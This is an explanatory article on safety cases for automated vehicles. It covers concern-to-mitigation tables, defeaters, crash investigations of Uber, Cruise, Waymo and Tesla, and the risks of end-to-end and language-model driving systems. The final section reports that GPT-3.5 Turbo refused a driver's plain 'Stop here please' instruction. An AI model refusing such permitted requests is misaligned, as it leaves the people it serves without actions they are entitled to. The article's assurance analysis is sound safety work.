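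A team could reduce a model's brittleness and update its table without lowering the crash rate, for instance if the crashes come from the planner. Nolte and colleagues argue that engineers separate "AI" from "non-AI" problems too sharply. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a hand-written rule for when to change lanes isn't an AI model, because people have defined it completely. But the people who wrote the rule also had to guess what the car would meet on the road.

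The remedy is to decide first how the vehicle must behave, then trace each requirement down to the components, whether or not they use machine learning. The table would become one part of that analysis. These suggestions come from a position paper and still need refinement and validation. But the argument for starting with the vehicle's behavior is hard to dispute, since even a perfect stop-sign detector can't prevent a crash if the planner doesn't use its output.

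### Looking only for support

A mitigation column encourages people to fill every cell. Once they have, the work looks finished, and few engineers will look for reasons an entry might be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret information in favour of existing beliefs) a natural risk for people whose job is to argue that a system is safe. Good outside reviewers help, but they typically review the work only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

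Waymo also writes its safety arguments as tables, but it has added columns to counter this bias. A row on fog for the stop-sign network might contain the following entries:

| Column | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Town streets, visibility of at least 350 m |
| Argument | The network detects stop signs early enough for the car to stop |
| Evidence | A link to the report on the fog tests |
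| Limitations and scope | The fog was artificial, and the lens was clean |
| Counter-argument | Slowing down in all fog would need less detection range; rejected because cars behind might not slow down |

The last column requires the authors to name an alternative and explain why they rejected it. A reviewer might find the explanation here weak and could say so. A table with only a concern and a mitigation would not have included the alternative. At Waymo, safety specialists who did not develop the methods write the arguments, experts on each method check them, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. But all of these people work for Waymo, and outsiders cannot read the completed tables.

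Assurance 2.0 makes the search for objections part of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a reason why an argument could fail, and they distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, for example because the car was tested on German signs but will drive on British roads. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the car passing a stop sign without stopping.

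The team has to answer each defeater, either by showing that it doesn't apply or by changing the car or the argument. Some doubts always remain, and the team must examine and consciously accept them. Engineers can also write a "countercase", a complete argument that the car is unsafe. A countercase seems the best protection against everyone's wish to finish the table, especially if the people writing it gain nothing from the car's release.

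Chen and colleagues list handling defeaters and confirmation bias in practice among the framework's remaining limitations. They add that people who maintain such cases by hand spend a lot of time on them and make inconsistent changes when a system evolves quickly.

Some critics distrust safety cases altogether. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that they encourage confirmation bias by asking people to show that a system is safe rather than look for ways it could cause harm. *SCAV'18* (2018), a report on a workshop about controlling autonomous vehicles, describes safety cases as structured judgements by expert committees, with no guarantee.

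The best-known evidence for this criticism is the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people working on its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The accident shows how badly a safety case can go wrong, but showing that safety cases lead to more accidents than fixed rules would require comparing similar systems.

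### Failures on the road

Official investigations are a useful check on the tables because investigators look for any cause, whether or not it involves machine learning. The most thorough report, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, concerns an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her earlier path each time the class changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

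The Bosch rows on limited specifiability and on rare cases fit these findings well, but no row covers the other factors in the crash. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors.

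In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to the engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, the car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). In a concern-to-mitigation table, a row on rare cases covers the misjudged collision but not the rule that made the car pull over. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its early reports to federal regulators, and later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

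A completed entry in the table does not show that the mitigation works, as Waymo's recall over school buses illustrates. Waymo's cars drove past stopped American school buses that had their red lights flashing and their fold-out stop signs extended. The company issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software.

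The count shows that the problem continued after Waymo had identified it and installed a remedy. The remedy may still have helped, because the cars drove for almost another year after that date. Whether a Bosch row fits depends on the cause. If the car failed to detect the folding sign, the concern might be brittleness or insufficient coverage. If it detected the sign and decided that it could pass, the fault lay in planning.

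Waymo issued two more recalls later that month. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. California had barred the cars from its freeways days before the recalls. State officials said three cars had driven into construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

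Police hand signals are rare in training data, so the row on insufficient coverage applies to them. But a car that stops for an officer and then sets off again may have seen the officer and misjudged when it could go. Robotaxis can also ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, but neither Bosch list has a row for staff giving wrong or late advice.

NHTSA is examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras of Teslas using the company's "Full Self-Driving" system. These crashes closely fit the table's rows on brittleness and uncertainty. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, as *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports. In July 2026, the agency demanded material related to an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us". Tesla had announced in 2021 that it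 would remove the front radar from two models. The investigators are also asking about 15 marketing statements and about a visibility warning that Tesla changed from red to yellow and silenced.

| Case | Bosch concerns that fit | Possible causes without a row |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Limited specifiability; rare cases | Delayed braking, distracted driver, safety culture |
| Cruise, 2023 | Rare cases | Rule for pulling over |
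| Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026 | Brittleness or insufficient coverage, if the car missed the sign | Planning, if the car saw it |
| Waymo, closed lanes and police signals, 2026 | Insufficient coverage; rare cases | Planning, remote assistance |
| Tesla in poor visibility, 2026 | Brittleness; uncertainty | Choice of sensors, driver warnings, marketing |

At least one perception concern could apply in every case, which supports the tables. In the two cases with finished investigations, however, perception was only part of what went wrong. The Bosch engineers could fairly say that they wrote their list for perception networks and never meant it to cover braking rules or a company's honesty. Other tools cover those, such as hazard analysis for the vehicle and audits of the manufacturer's safety management. But a reader could mistake a complete perception table for a complete account of the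 risk.

Five well-publicised cases can't show what share of failures the tables miss. When a mitigation prevents a crash, nobody writes a report about it. Some official files also contain only allegations. For example, NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2026) concerns a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, which links to three videos as evidence. The agency opened the file to decide whether to investigate the claim.

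### One network from camera to steering wheel

Sorting failures into perception and planning is harder if a single network does both. In October 2025, NHTSA began evaluating about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that cars using "Full Self-Driving" had run red lights and entered oncoming lanes, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). If one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, an investigator may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect a red light or detected it but didn't stop the car.

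Abrecht and colleagues limit their list to perception without a feedback loop, where the network's output doesn't affect its next input. A stop-sign detector that misses a sign in one frame still gets a normal image in the next. But if an end-to-end driving network steers slightly too far left, the next image shows the road from a position that human drivers rarely take, so the training data may contain few similar images. The network is then more likely to make another error.

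A simple worst case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network has a probability $\varepsilon$ of making an error at each step, and after its first error it never recovers. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of bad steps is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon t \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, this gives about 5 bad steps. A detector with the same error rate but no feedback would have 0.1. Real networks can often correct small errors, especially if the training data include recoveries. But engineers need a simulator or a real car to measure how well a network does this. A test on recorded video can't measure it, because the recorded car doesn't respond to the network's commands.

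Several rows also change meaning. The labels are now the actions of human drivers, so labelling quality means how well those people drove. A requirement to detect signs within 80 metres cannot be applied if the network doesn't report signs. A team could add an output for signs, but would then have to show that the network uses that output when it brakes.

End-to-end designs also make formal verification more useful. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) applies it to networks that steer directly from camera images in poor visibility. Simulation can test only selected fog densities, but verification can cover a whole range of visibility by representing it as a set of possible inputs and calculating limits that the steering command cannot exceed. Because these limits apply to the steering itself, engineers don't have to work out how a missed object would affect it. However, a limit on one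 steering command doesn't limit the car's path, because each command changes the next image.

### Language models in the car

Language models make the passenger's words a new input to the car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examine such systems under ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes the driver's words and has a language model choose a command for the car. They gave each of four models 30 spoken instructions, ten each for motorways, junctions and parking. The last column of the table shows how far a car would travel at 50 km/h during the longest delay.

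| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance during the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105 s | 1,460 m |

The original Bosch table has no row for slow computation, although the list from Valeo and Volkswagen does. Feakins and colleagues tested only preview versions of Google's models in one setup, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that models which reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. Developers have since released newer models, and a small model inside the car might respond much faster. The delays in those tests still show that a team has to measure the slowest responses as well as the average.

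The choice of command was also a problem. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not help with that request. In another test, the driver asked the car to slow down and move to the right, but the transcription software produced no text and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. The row on brittleness partly covers the second error. The refusal resembles misalignment in the revised Bosch list, but it probably comes from training unrelated to driving, which teaches a general-purpose model to decline harmful requests.

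The four models agreed with a simple keyword rule on 57% to 70% of the 30 instructions. This agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because the rule was sometimes wrong. For "Please speed up", the rule's answer was a lane change to the left, and all four models gave the same answer. The sample is also too small to estimate how often such errors occur, and Feakins and colleagues present the results only as proof that the errors are possible.

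A more basic difficulty is that the carmaker doesn't build the model. The Bosch rows on data, labels and the separation of test images all require control over a network's training, but a company that buys access to a general-purpose model can't choose its training data. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five methods for aligning a system with human values and intentions, including adversarial testing and an explicit statement of the values. In practice, the statement may be a written instruction to the model, and nobody can rely on the model to follow it until they have tested this in the car. Feakins and colleagues had to mark parts of their safety argument for delayed steering as incomplete, including the goal for a safety monitor.

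*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fill part of this gap. It covers systems in which one model drives the car using camera images and spoken or written instructions. Passengers can create hazards in these systems, for example by telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. The paper offers two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for carrying out safe ones, and applies them to SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator.

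The two templates need to be used together, because a car that refused every instruction would meet the first goal but would also refuse to stop when a passenger asked. To find the dangerous instructions, Yu and colleagues work through nine driving situations, such as overtaking, turning round and reversing. These situations don't include parking or pulling away from the kerb, so a team has to extend the list before it can rely on the templates.
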